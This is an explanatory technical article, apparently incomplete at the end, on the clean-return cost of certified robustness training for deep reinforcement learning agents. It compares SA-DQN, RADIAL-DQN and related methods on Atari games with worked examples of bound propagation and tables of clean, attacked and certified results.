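# The clean-return cost of certified robustness in reinforcement learning

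## What is measured: clean return, perturbed observations and certificates

Certified robustness in reinforcement learning is a mathematical guarantee that an agent will take the same action, or nearly the same action, when small errors corrupt its input. Ordinary training does not produce it. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) could certify none of the actions of conventionally trained agents on four Atari games. Researchers therefore add a term to the training objective that penalizes sensitivity to small changes in the input. This term can also change the agent's performance on accurate input, and published measurements of the change range from a clear loss on some tasks to a gain on others.

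### Agents, returns and the three base algorithms

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation of its environment's state, such as a game screen or a robot's joint angles, then takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The environment then moves to its next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

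The *return* is the total reward over an episode, meaning one game or one attempt at a task. Training algorithms usually maximize a discounted version, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ a little under 1 (Zhang and colleagues use 0.99). Result tables give the undiscounted total, averaged over episodes. *Clean return* is that average when nothing disturbs the observations; papers also call it natural or nominal reward.

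A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Given correct Q-values for the best possible play, an agent can act optimally by picking the action with the largest one. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates these values with a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one number per action. The algorithm stores past steps in a memory and trains on small batches drawn from it. For a step that led from state s through action a to reward r and a new state s′, it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts the network's weights to move Q(s, a) toward the target. An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so during training DQN uses *ε-greedy exploration*, acting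 at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the top action. From here on, ε denotes only the size of a perturbation.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates each action's *advantage*, how much better it turned out than the average for that state. It then raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest. In each update, a clipping rule removes any incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a set range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) suits tasks where an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints. One network outputs the action and a second estimates its Q-value. Training adds random noise to the actions for exploration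 and moves the first network toward actions with higher estimated Q-values.

Robustness papers commonly test agents on Atari games, MuJoCo and ProcGen. Atari games have pixel inputs and a handful of discrete actions, and the four used as standard in this literature are Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents make robot bodies walk, hop or reach. Its inputs are short lists of numbers (11 for the one-legged Hopper, 376 for Humanoid) and its actions are continuous. ProcGen generates game levels by algorithm, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained on 200 levels of each game and evaluated on the full distribution of levels.

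### The perturbed observation

The threat concerns only what the agent observes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a car that finds its position by GPS and plans a route around a wall. If the plan depends on an exact reading, a small GPS error can make the car hit the wall, even though the error changes neither the car's true position nor the wall's. They formalize this as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The SA-MDP adds an adversary ν, a function that replaces the true state s with a false observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), and the environment continues from s. Changes to the physics, such as a heavier robot leg, are a different problem with a different theory.

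The permitted set is nearly always a box, meaning that all components of the observation may change at once, each by at most the *perturbation budget* ε in either direction. For Atari the usual budget is 1/255 of the pixel range, which is one step of brightness in an 8-bit image. For simulated robots, researchers first rescale each component by its typical variation, and the budget differs by task, with 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.2 for Ant. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) points out that authors often choose the budget empirically, that it has no direct interpretation in terms of lost performance, and that a budget suited to one environment or algorithm can be unsuitable for another. A clean-return cost therefore always applies to robustness at one particular ε, and is hard to compare between tasks with different budgets.

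*Attacked return* is the average return when a stated attack perturbs every observation within the budget. The common attack on Atari agents is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the pixels over several small steps to change the network's chosen action, while keeping the result inside the box. It sharply lowers the return of standard agents, meaning agents trained without any robustness term. At 1/255, the standard DQN of Zhang and colleagues fell from 34.0 to 0.0 on Freeway and from 21 to −21 on Pong, the worst possible score. But a weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. Oikarinen and colleagues found that PGD sometimes *raised* an agent's score, because it aims only for a different action, which may happen to be better. A stronger attack might have lowered the score in the same episodes.

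### What a certificate proves

A certificate does not depend on any particular attack. The basic technique is *bound propagation*, in which the verifier takes a whole range of inputs and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's values at each layer.

A made-up network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two actions, "go" and "wait". The hidden layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The outputs are Q(go) = 2h₁ + h₂ and Q(wait) = h₁ − h₂. On accurate inputs, Q(go) is 2.2 and Q(wait) is 0.8, so the agent chooses "go". A perturbation can then move each input by up to ε.

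| Quantity | Accurate input | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Q(go) | 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Q(wait) | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0 to 1.4 |

At ε = 0.1, the lower bound on Q(go) is 1.6 and the upper bound on Q(wait) is 1.2, so no perturbation within the budget can change the action. This proof doesn't require running an attack. At ε = 0.2, the two ranges overlap between 1.2 and 1.4, so the certificate fails.

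Yet the action is still safe at ε = 0.2, because Q(go) − Q(wait) equals h₁ + 2h₂, which never drops below 0.6. The table uses *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which gives loose bounds here because it takes h₁ = 0.6 for the worst case of "go" and h₁ = 1.4 for the best case of "wait", although h₁ cannot have both values at once. Tighter methods carry linear expressions backward through the network and bound the difference between the two outputs directly, but they need more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated that IBP takes about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network. They considered it too loose and unstable for training, so they combined it with linear bounds, in the manner of CROWN-IBP. Oikarinen and colleagues chose plain IBP for its speed.

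*Certified training* puts bounds like these into the loss function. The network's weights then change so that the ranges separate, and the verifier can prove more afterwards. The usual summary of success is the *action certification rate*, the share of steps in test episodes at which the verifier proves that the chosen action stays the same for every allowed perturbation. Where actions are continuous, some change is unavoidable, and the certificate is an upper limit on how far the action can move. (Randomized smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the observation, gives a probabilistic guarantee and works for any network.)

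Each proof covers a single action in a single state, while a user of the agent presumably cares about the return. Zhang and colleagues write that for most tasks a "certified reward" comparable to the certified test error of an image classifier is impossible to obtain, because the environment's dynamics and rewards are too complex. They make an exception for Pong, where their certified agent had a proof for every action in the test episodes. Those episodes would have played out identically under any allowed perturbation, so their score is certified too, but only for the starting conditions of those episodes.

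If even one step is uncertified, the clean return is no longer guaranteed under attack. On BankHeist 98.4% of steps were certified. At each of the others, the verifier must consider every action the adversary might induce and every state that follows. With three possible actions at each of twenty uncertified steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, trajectories to run. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this exhaustive search on a small problem, reaching the first reward in Freeway within 80 frames. For full games they propose Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which follows only the branch where the agent takes the lowest-valued action still possible at each step. This gives an estimate rather than a proven bound, though in the small Freeway test it agreed with the exhaustive search on all but a few episodes.

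Oikarinen and colleagues also refuse to call their method a "certified defense", the customary name. They consider it misleading because such training "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". That seems right for the whole field, because even though certified training makes certificates easier to obtain, someone still has to compute one for each state the agent meets. Work on performance guarantees has continued since 2020, for instance in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), so the remark about certified reward describes the difficulty of the general case and does not rule out useful lower bounds. Papers on training still mainly report action certificates and attacked returns.

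### The clean-return cost

The *clean-return cost* is the fall in clean return relative to a standard agent trained with the same algorithm and protocol:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{R_{\text{standard}} - R_{\text{robust}}}{R_{\text{standard}}}$$

A negative cost means that the agent trained for certified robustness scored higher than the standard one. On Freeway, where the player scores a point for each crossing of a busy road, Zhang and colleagues report a clean return of 34.0 for the standard DQN and 30.0 for the agent they trained with certified bounds. The cost is 4.0 / 34.0, or 11.8%. Oikarinen and colleagues re-evaluated both kinds of agent and got 33.9 and 30.0, a cost of 11.5%.

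A robust agent's score should be compared with that of a standard agent trained under the same protocol. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 6 million frames, while most DQN papers use 20 million, and they warn that their scores may therefore be lower than other published baselines. Dividing their robust agent's score by a standard score from another paper would mix the loss due to robustness with the loss due to shorter training.

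Percentages work for Freeway because its scores start at zero. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the formula overstates the loss. In the same study, a comparison agent trained on attacked frames without certified bounds scored 10.1, while the standard agent scored 21.0. The formula gives a clean-return cost of 52%, but the agent lost 10.9 of a possible 42 points, which is 26%. An agent that lost every rally would have a cost of 200%. Because the standard agent already has the maximum Pong score, no robust agent can show a gain.

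The formula also gives the wrong sign when returns are negative. In Reacher, a MuJoCo task in which a robot arm must reach a target, returns are negative and closer to zero is better. Zhang and colleagues report −4.37 for standard DDPG and −5.24 for the version with certified bounds, a small deterioration. The formula divides the difference of 0.87 by −4.37 and yields −20%, which looks like a gain. Taking the absolute value of the denominator corrects the sign, but the percentage still depends on an arbitrary zero point. For Pong and Reacher, it is less misleading to compare the two raw returns.

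The ± figures also need care. For the Freeway scores above, Zhang and colleagues give the standard deviation over 50 episodes, while Oikarinen and colleagues give the standard error of the mean over 20 runs, which is much smaller for the same spread. In Reacher the standard deviations are 1.54 and 2.06, larger than the difference between the agents. Neither the standard deviation nor the standard error captures variation between training runs, where the same code with another random seed can yield a much better or worse agent. To show that variation, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents at least 15 times and DDPG agents 11 times per setting.

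### A bound on the loss under attack

The theory behind much of this training is a theorem about the SA-MDP, Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues. Write V(s) for the expected discounted return of a policy π from state s with accurate observations, and Ṽ(s) for the same quantity against the strongest possible adversary. Then

$$\max_{s}\,\bigl[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\bigr]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\bigr)$$

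Here D_TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The return lost to the adversary is at most α times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can cause in the action distribution. The constant α depends on γ and the largest reward, but not on the policy.

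The proof treats the agent with corrupted observations as another policy in the undisturbed environment. An existing theorem limits the gap in return between any two policies in terms of the distance between their action probabilities. One part of the limit covers reward lost directly through different actions, and the other covers the loss from drifting into different states. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the first part, which was missing a factor of 1/(1−γ). The correction changes the constant from 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] to 2/(1−γ)² times the largest absolute reward.

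For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction moves α from 19,802 to 20,000, which makes no practical difference. The size of the constant is a bigger problem. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no adversary can take away more than 200, and the bound is informative only if the action distribution shifts by less than 0.01 in every state. A DQN picks one action outright, so the distance is either 0 or 1. The adversary has no effect if it cannot change the action in any state, but if it can change the action in even one, the bound is far above any possible loss. The theorem is best read as a reason for penalizing sensitivity during training, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it. Their penalty, a *robustness regularizer*, sums the largest change in the policy's output at each state in a training batch.

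A policy that ignores its observations has the same action distribution everywhere, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero and perturbing the observations cannot lower its return. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, a policy that flips a coin in every state loses nothing under attack but earns half of the best possible clean return. The theorem limits the difference between clean and attacked return but gives no lower bound on clean return.

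Robust training minimizes the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus λ times the robustness regularizer, and only the ordinary loss favours policies that collect reward. Andam and colleagues count the weight λ among the most important settings in robust training, and note that researchers typically choose it by trying several values and then hold it fixed. Too small a weight leaves the agent open to attack, and too large a weight pushes it toward the coin-flipper. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger weight could give their PPO agents a tighter certificate but worse performance.

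## Atari: SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN on four games

Later papers on robust Atari agents usually use SA-DQN (Zhang et al., 2020) and RADIAL-DQN (Oikarinen et al., 2021) as baselines. Both methods add a robustness regularizer to the DQN loss, use the usual perturbation budget of 1/255 in training, and were tested on the four standard games. The regularizers differ in how far apart they push the Q-values of competing actions, which affects how well the agent plays on unperturbed frames.

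### The SA-DQN loss

A perturbation harms a DQN only if it lifts a different action to the top of the Q-values. Write a* for the action the network prefers on the accurate observation s. The SA-DQN regularizer is

$$\sum_{s}\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\ -c\Bigr\}$$

The inner expression is the largest amount by which any other action's value can exceed that of a* within the perturbation box. If it is negative, a* has the highest value everywhere in the box. The loss falls as a*'s smallest lead in the box grows, until that lead reaches c, and is flat after that. This is a hinge loss with margin c, which Oikarinen and colleagues give as 1 for SA-DQN.

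Finding the exact maximum over the box takes too much computation during training, so Zhang and colleagues use two substitutes. One runs a PGD attack and uses the worst observation it finds, which may understate the maximum. The other computes an upper bound, which may overstate the maximum, by convex relaxation, a family of techniques that includes CROWN-IBP. Only the second version trains the network to have tight provable bounds.

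Unlike an image classifier trained on human-supplied labels, SA-DQN has no label for the right action. Its regularizer therefore trains the network to keep its current highest-ranked action under perturbation, even if that action is a mistake. The training schedule leaves some time to correct such mistakes. The first 1.5 million of 6 million steps use no regularizer. The perturbation budget then grows from 0 to 1/255 over 4 million steps and stays there for the last half million.

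### Why a fixed margin distorts Q-values

The perturbation box includes the accurate observation, so to satisfy the SA-DQN margin, the network must put Q(s, a*) at least 1 above every other Q-value on that observation too. The true gap in value between two actions is often far smaller than 1.

Suppose a Freeway agent will complete its next crossing, worth one point, in 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, that point is worth 0.605 now, or 0.599 if the agent hesitates for one step. Counting that crossing alone, the correct gap between moving and hesitating is 0.006, but the margin requires a gap more than 160 times as large. The network can meet the margin only by overstating the value of the better action, understating that of the worse one, or both. The ordinary DQN loss pulls the values back toward the true returns, so the result is a compromise that depends on the regularizer's weight, which Zhang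 and colleagues choose from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. An overstated value can also spread to earlier states, because the training target for each state contains the highest Q-value of the next one.

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for this bias in an episode of Freeway. They compared each predicted Q-value with the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated. Their own agent's errors were smaller. They call the bias "potentially problematic", which is fair because a network with inflated Q-values still plays perfectly if it ranks the actions correctly.

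### The RADIAL loss

RADIAL-DQN makes both the penalty and the margin depend on how much the choice of action matters. Write Q̲ and Q̄ for the lower and upper bounds of a Q-value over the box, a for the action taken in the stored step, and D(y) for the gap max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)). For each state in the batch, the loss is

$$\sum_{y} D(y)\cdot\max\Bigl(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 D(y)\Bigr)$$

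The second factor measures how much the ranges of the two actions overlap, with a margin of half the gap between their Q-values. A network with correct Q-values can satisfy this, because the loss never requires a gap larger than the real one. The first factor keeps the penalty small when the two actions are nearly equal in value, on the reasoning that switching to an equally good action does no damage. The optimizer treats D as a constant, so the loss does not train the network to shrink the gap itself.

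The toy network with the actions "go" and "wait" shows how the RADIAL and SA-DQN penalties differ. At ε = 0.1 its Q-values were 2.2 and 0.8, and the interval bounds left 0.4 between the two ranges. RADIAL's target separation is 0.7, half the gap of 1.4, so the shortfall is 0.3. The penalty is the gap times the shortfall, 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. In another state, suppose the Q-values are 1.5 and 1.4 and each can move by 0.2. The ranges overlap by 0.3, the margin adds 0.05, and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. The SA-DQN hinge, computed from the same ranges, is −0.4 for the first state and 0.3 for the second. SA-DQN therefore penalizes the second state more, although the choice of action there hardly affects the return.

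The full objective weights the ordinary DQN loss at 0.8 and the overlap loss at 0.2. Oikarinen and colleagues did not tune the fraction of one half, and the other fractions they tried produced much worse agents on RoadRunner.

### Attacks or bounds during training

Zhang and colleagues evaluated each agent over 50 episodes. Each cell below gives the clean return, the return under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, and the action certification rate. The standard agent's RoadRunner scores come from the re-evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues.

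| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN (PGD) | SA-DQN (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0 | 21.0 / 21.0 / 1.000 |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1308.4 / 56.4 / 0 | 1245.2 / 1006.0 / 0 | 1235.4 / 1232.4 / 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0 | 44,638 / 44,732 / 0.475 |

The PGD-trained agents have a certification rate of zero on every game, including Pong, where the attack never lowered the agent's score. A rate of zero means only that the verifier found no proof of robustness. This version of the loss doesn't use the verifier's bounds, so training does nothing to keep them tight.

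The loss of clean return from certified training is clearest on Freeway. Training against attacks lowered clean return by 0.1 points, while training with bounds lowered it by 4.0 points, or 11.8%. Both agents used the hinge loss, so the fixed margin can't explain the drop by itself. A plausible reason is that the bounds overestimate how much an attack can change the Q-values, so the gap between Q-values has to cover the margin plus the slack in the bounds. But the agent trained with bounds has a proof for every action, and its return under attack is 6.3 points higher.

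On BankHeist, the two versions lose almost the same share of their clean return, 4.8% and 5.6%. Most of that loss seems to come from robust training itself, whether or not it uses bounds.

On RoadRunner, the order is reversed. The PGD-trained agent scored about 22% below the standard agent's re-evaluated score of 43,390, while the agent trained with bounds scored slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues give no explanation. DQN computes its training targets with an older copy of the network, and for SA-DQN on this game they refreshed that copy every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000 because it helped training converge. The comparison with the standard agent thus includes a change unrelated to robustness.

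Oikarinen and colleagues also tried tighter bounds. When they replaced plain interval bounds with CROWN-IBP, the clean return of RADIAL-DQN rose from 33.2 to 34.0 on Freeway and fell from 44,495 to 35,240 on RoadRunner. In both papers, the looser bounds went with a lower score on Freeway and a higher one on RoadRunner. These are too few training runs to establish a rule, but they count against the idea that clean return always improves as the bounds get tighter.

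### RADIAL-DQN against its standard agent

Oikarinen and colleagues report means over 20 evaluation runs. Their SA-DQN is the convex version, and a negative cost is a gain.

| Game | Standard DQN | SA-DQN | SA-DQN cost | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.5% | 33.2 | 2.1% |
| BankHeist | 1325.5 | 1237.6 | 6.6% | 1349.5 | −1.8% |
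| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 45,870 | −5.7% | 44,495 | −2.5% |

RADIAL-DQN lost much less clean return than SA-DQN on Freeway and scored higher than the standard agent on BankHeist and RoadRunner. The RoadRunner gain of 1,105 points could easily be chance, since the standard error of RADIAL's own mean is 1,165. The BankHeist gain of 24 points, with standard errors of 5.7 and 1.7, is unlikely to come from chance variation between episodes.

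RADIAL-DQN's small gains may come partly or wholly from longer training. Oikarinen and colleagues started with the standard agents that Zhang and colleagues had released, which had trained for 6 million steps, and trained them for another 4.5 million with the RADIAL loss. They compared the results with standard agents that had stopped at 6 million steps. For the same reason, the 2.1% drop in clean return on Freeway may understate how much the RADIAL loss lowers return. A comparison with a standard agent trained for 10.5 million steps would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

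The same loss gave different results with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy directly, with many copies of the agent playing in parallel. On BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C scored 1036.5, 6.5% less than standard A3C's 1109.0, whereas RADIAL-DQN had scored higher than standard DQN. The two A3C agents scored nearly the same on RoadRunner, at 34,825 and 34,420, and both got the maximum score on Pong. They can't be compared on Freeway because standard A3C never learned the game.

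### Greedy Worst-Case Reward and the certification rate

Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) is the total reward when the agent takes the lowest-valued action still possible at every step. An action is possible if the upper bound on its Q-value over the perturbation box is at least the highest lower bound among all actions. The number of computations grows linearly with episode length.

In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the highest lower bound is 1.2, for "go", and the upper bound for "wait" is 1.4. Because 1.4 exceeds 1.2, both actions count as possible and GWC makes the agent wait, although no real perturbation of that size could do so. Loose bounds therefore make the score too pessimistic. GWC's greedy choice of action can also make the score too optimistic, since a sequence of moderately bad actions may do more damage than taking the worst-looking action at every step. This explains the few episodes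 in the small Freeway test where GWC disagreed with the exhaustive search.

The next table lists GWC and the certification rate, both at 1/255. It also gives returns under PGD at the training budget and at five times that budget.

| Game | Agent | Certification rate | GWC | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 0.894 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
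| Freeway | SA-DQN | 1.000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 0.998 | 33.25 | 33.35 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 0.976 | 1196.5 | 1237.0 | 1130.0 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 0.981 | 1344.5 | 1349.5 | 1182.5 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 0.602 | 0 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 0.994 | 45,770 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

SA-DQN is certified for every action on Freeway but scores lower than RADIAL-DQN, which lacks a certificate for 0.2% of steps. A certificate guarantees that the action stays the same, not that it is a good one. As an extreme example, Oikarinen and colleagues trained an agent with a second RADIAL loss, which minimizes an upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss under perturbation. On Freeway, that agent had a certification rate of 1.000 and scored 21.75 both on unperturbed frames and at every attack strength, as one would expect if its actions depended little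 on the screen.

The certification rate also weights every step equally. One changed action early in a game can leave the agent much worse off, while a switch between two equally good moves does no harm. The RADIAL loss allows such harmless switches, which probably explains why RADIAL-DQN got the maximum GWC score on Pong even though about a tenth of its actions were uncertified.

On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD but had a GWC of zero. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two, since PGD may be too weak an attack and GWC may be too harsh an estimate. Standard A3C, which had no robust training, shows a similar gap, with 31,040 under PGD at 1/255 and a GWC of zero. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, make it less sensitive to small pixel changes.

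### One trained agent behind each score

Zhang and colleagues report repeated training runs for PPO and DDPG but not for DQN, and they stress that Atari training is resource-intensive. The 20 runs that Oikarinen and colleagues report are repeated evaluations of a trained agent. As far as the two papers show, each DQN score comes from a single training run.

Re-evaluations of SA-DQN agree closely on the simpler games. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a paper on the later method CAR-DQN, again reports SA-DQN scores of 30.0 on Freeway and 1236.0 on BankHeist.

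This agreement is to be expected if everyone tests the agents that Zhang and colleagues released. It shows that the scores can be measured again, but not whether a new training run would reach them.

RoadRunner scores vary more between papers. The standard agent's clean return is 43,390 in the RADIAL paper and 41,492 in the earlier CAR-DQN paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024). Liang, Sun and colleagues report 45,527 in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). SA-DQN scores 46,372 in the 2025 paper, 11.8% above the 2024 figure for the standard agent, but Liang and colleagues report it 2.0% below their standard agent. SA-DQN's certification rate ranges from 0.475 in the original paper to 0.602 in the RADIAL paper and 0.819 in the 2025 paper. Differences between the papers' verifiers could explain this range, since a tighter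 verifier proves more about the same network.

Liang and colleagues, unlike the others, state that each of their results uses ten seeds. They introduce WocaR-DQN, which trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst attack and steers the agent toward actions for which this estimate is high. Its regularizer gives more weight to states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values, similar to RADIAL's weighting. WocaR-DQN lost 8.2% of clean return on Freeway, 6.7% on BankHeist, 3.0% on RoadRunner and none on Pong.

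In the same table, RADIAL-DQN scores 1178 on BankHeist, compared with 1349.5 in its own paper. It scored 1.8% above the standard agent in its own paper but 9.9% below the standard agent in Liang and colleagues' paper. Liang and colleagues write that they trained all baselines for 6 million frames, so their RADIAL agent may have had a shorter training schedule than the original. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) supports the idea that training made the difference. It reports better results for RADIAL on two Atari games than Liang and colleagues did, and suggests its use of the released RADIAL agents as a possible reason. The two RADIAL scores on BankHeist differ by 171 points, about twice the largest gap in clean return (88 points) between a standard DQN and an SA-DQN or RADIAL-DQN agent in the tables above for that game.

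The later papers also test the agents against stronger attacks. At 3/255, Liang and colleagues found that RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576 on RoadRunner under PGD but only 1,290 under PA-AD, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most damaging perturbations. The 2024 belief-based study found that the released RADIAL agents withstood small perturbation budgets but failed under large ones. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that smoothed agents outperformed RADIAL-DQN in most settings, though on RoadRunner they did so only when smoothing was combined with robust training.

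## When certified training fails to learn

In the RADIAL paper's main comparison, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN learned to play all four games, and the largest loss of clean return was 11.5%, for SA-DQN on Freeway. Other runs, some with only one setting changed, lost from about a third of the clean return to all of it. The table pairs each low score with a higher score from a comparable agent. The PPO agent in the last row was trained without certified bounds.

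| Agent | Game | Clean return | Comparable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, interval bounds | BankHeist | 0.0 | 1237.6 (tighter bounds) |
| RADIAL-DQN, margin 0.75 | BankHeist | 896 | 1349.5 (margin 0.5) |
| RADIAL-DQN, margin 0.75 | RoadRunner | 4,870 | 44,495 (margin 0.5) |
| RADIAL-DQN, upper-bound loss | Freeway | 21.75 | 33.2 (overlap loss) |
| RADIAL-DQN, upper-bound loss | Pong | 9.9 | 21.0 (overlap loss) |
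| RS-DQN, certified | Pong | 5.13 | 20.20 (standard DQN) |
| PPO, every step attacked | Hopper | 6.1 | 3167.6 (standard PPO) |

Certified training may fail to learn for three reasons. A network can satisfy a robustness penalty by ignoring its input. Loose bounds can make the penalty hard to satisfy in any other way. An agent that plays badly during training may also see too few useful states to learn from. The evidence for loose bounds is fairly direct, but the evidence on exploration is almost all indirect.

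### Loose bounds and a fixed margin

Oikarinen and colleagues retrained SA-DQN with plain interval bounds in place of the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. On BankHeist, the retrained agent scored 0.0 in every evaluation run, with or without an attack. On Pong, it still got the maximum score on unperturbed frames but fell to −20.65 under an attack of 5/255. They tried only these two games because they lacked time.

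The bounds changed and the loss did not, so loose bounds are the best-supported cause. They can't be the whole cause, because RADIAL-DQN scored 1349.5 on BankHeist with the same kind of bounds. SA-DQN's fixed margin probably made them harmful. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the lead of "go" over "wait" never drops below 0.6, so it falls short of SA-DQN's margin of 1 by at most 0.4. The interval bounds put the worst-case lead at −0.2, which is 1.2 short. The resulting penalty is at least three times as large as the true worst case warrants.

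A network can shrink the slack by reducing the weights through which the screen affects the Q-values. In the limit, the Q-values no longer depend on the screen. The network can still use constant terms to give one action a lead of 1 everywhere, which minimizes the SA-DQN penalty. Nobody has reported whether the BankHeist agent's Q-values stopped depending on the screen, and we can't tell from its score of zero, which means only that it robbed no banks.

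The failure on BankHeist supports Zhang and colleagues' concern that interval bounds make training unstable, but the game was already difficult for ordinary training. Their standard DQN did not converge reliably on it within 6 million steps, so they cut the learning rate from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵. Extra instability would presumably do more damage on BankHeist than on Pong.

### Margins that are too strict

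RADIAL-DQN avoids the fixed margin by asking for a separation equal to a fraction m of the gap D between two Q-values, with m = 0.5 by default. Write w for the distance from the higher Q-value down to its lower bound plus the distance from the other Q-value up to its upper bound. The penalty is zero when

$$w \le (1-m)\,D$$

At m = 0.5, there is no penalty as long as the uncertainty in the two Q-values is at most half the gap between them. At m = 0.75, the limit is a quarter of the gap. In the toy network at ε = 0.1, the uncertainty w is 1.0 and the gap D is 1.4, so the penalty is 0 at m = 0.25, 0.42 at m = 0.5, and 0.91 at m = 0.75.

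Oikarinen and colleagues tried all three fractions on two games:

| Game | m | Clean return | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.25 | 1347.5 | 1214.5 | 1113.5 |
| BankHeist | 0.5 | 1349.5 | 1349.5 | 1182.5 |
| BankHeist | 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 11,220 |
| RoadRunner | 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner | 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

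They think that a fraction of 0.75 is too strict and that the agent collapses to "some simple policy with lower reward". The first claim has good support, since only the margin changed, but the second is a conjecture. The scores at 0.75 are the same at every attack strength, which is consistent with an agent that ignores the screen. A good agent can show the same pattern, though, and the default agent on BankHeist scored 1349.5 both on accurate frames and under attack at 1/255. An agent that ignored the screen would also be unlikely to earn 896 points in BankHeist, because the player must steer a car through a maze to reach the banks.

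Lack of exploration is an unlikely cause here. RADIAL training starts from a standard agent that plays well, scoring 43,390 on RoadRunner. If the runs with other margins started the same way, the agent with m = 0.75 could score at first and lost that ability during robust training.

On RoadRunner, the agent trained with m = 0.25 had a clean return 54% below that of the default agent. This doesn't fit the theory that strictness lowers clean return, because a weaker requirement should interfere less with ordinary learning. With one trained agent per setting, the drop may reflect how much RoadRunner scores vary between training runs. If so, part of the much larger drop at 0.75 could also come from this variation.

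The same appendix contains a symmetric variant of the loss that applies the penalty more often. The default penalty vanishes if the stored action has the lowest Q-value, because D is then zero for every other action. The symmetric variant also penalizes overlap in the opposite direction. It lowered clean return by 1.8% on BankHeist and by 21.6% on RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that stricter enforcement makes a wrong ranking of actions harder to correct later. This is plausible because the loss protects whatever ranking the network currently has, but they did not test it.

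### The upper-bound loss

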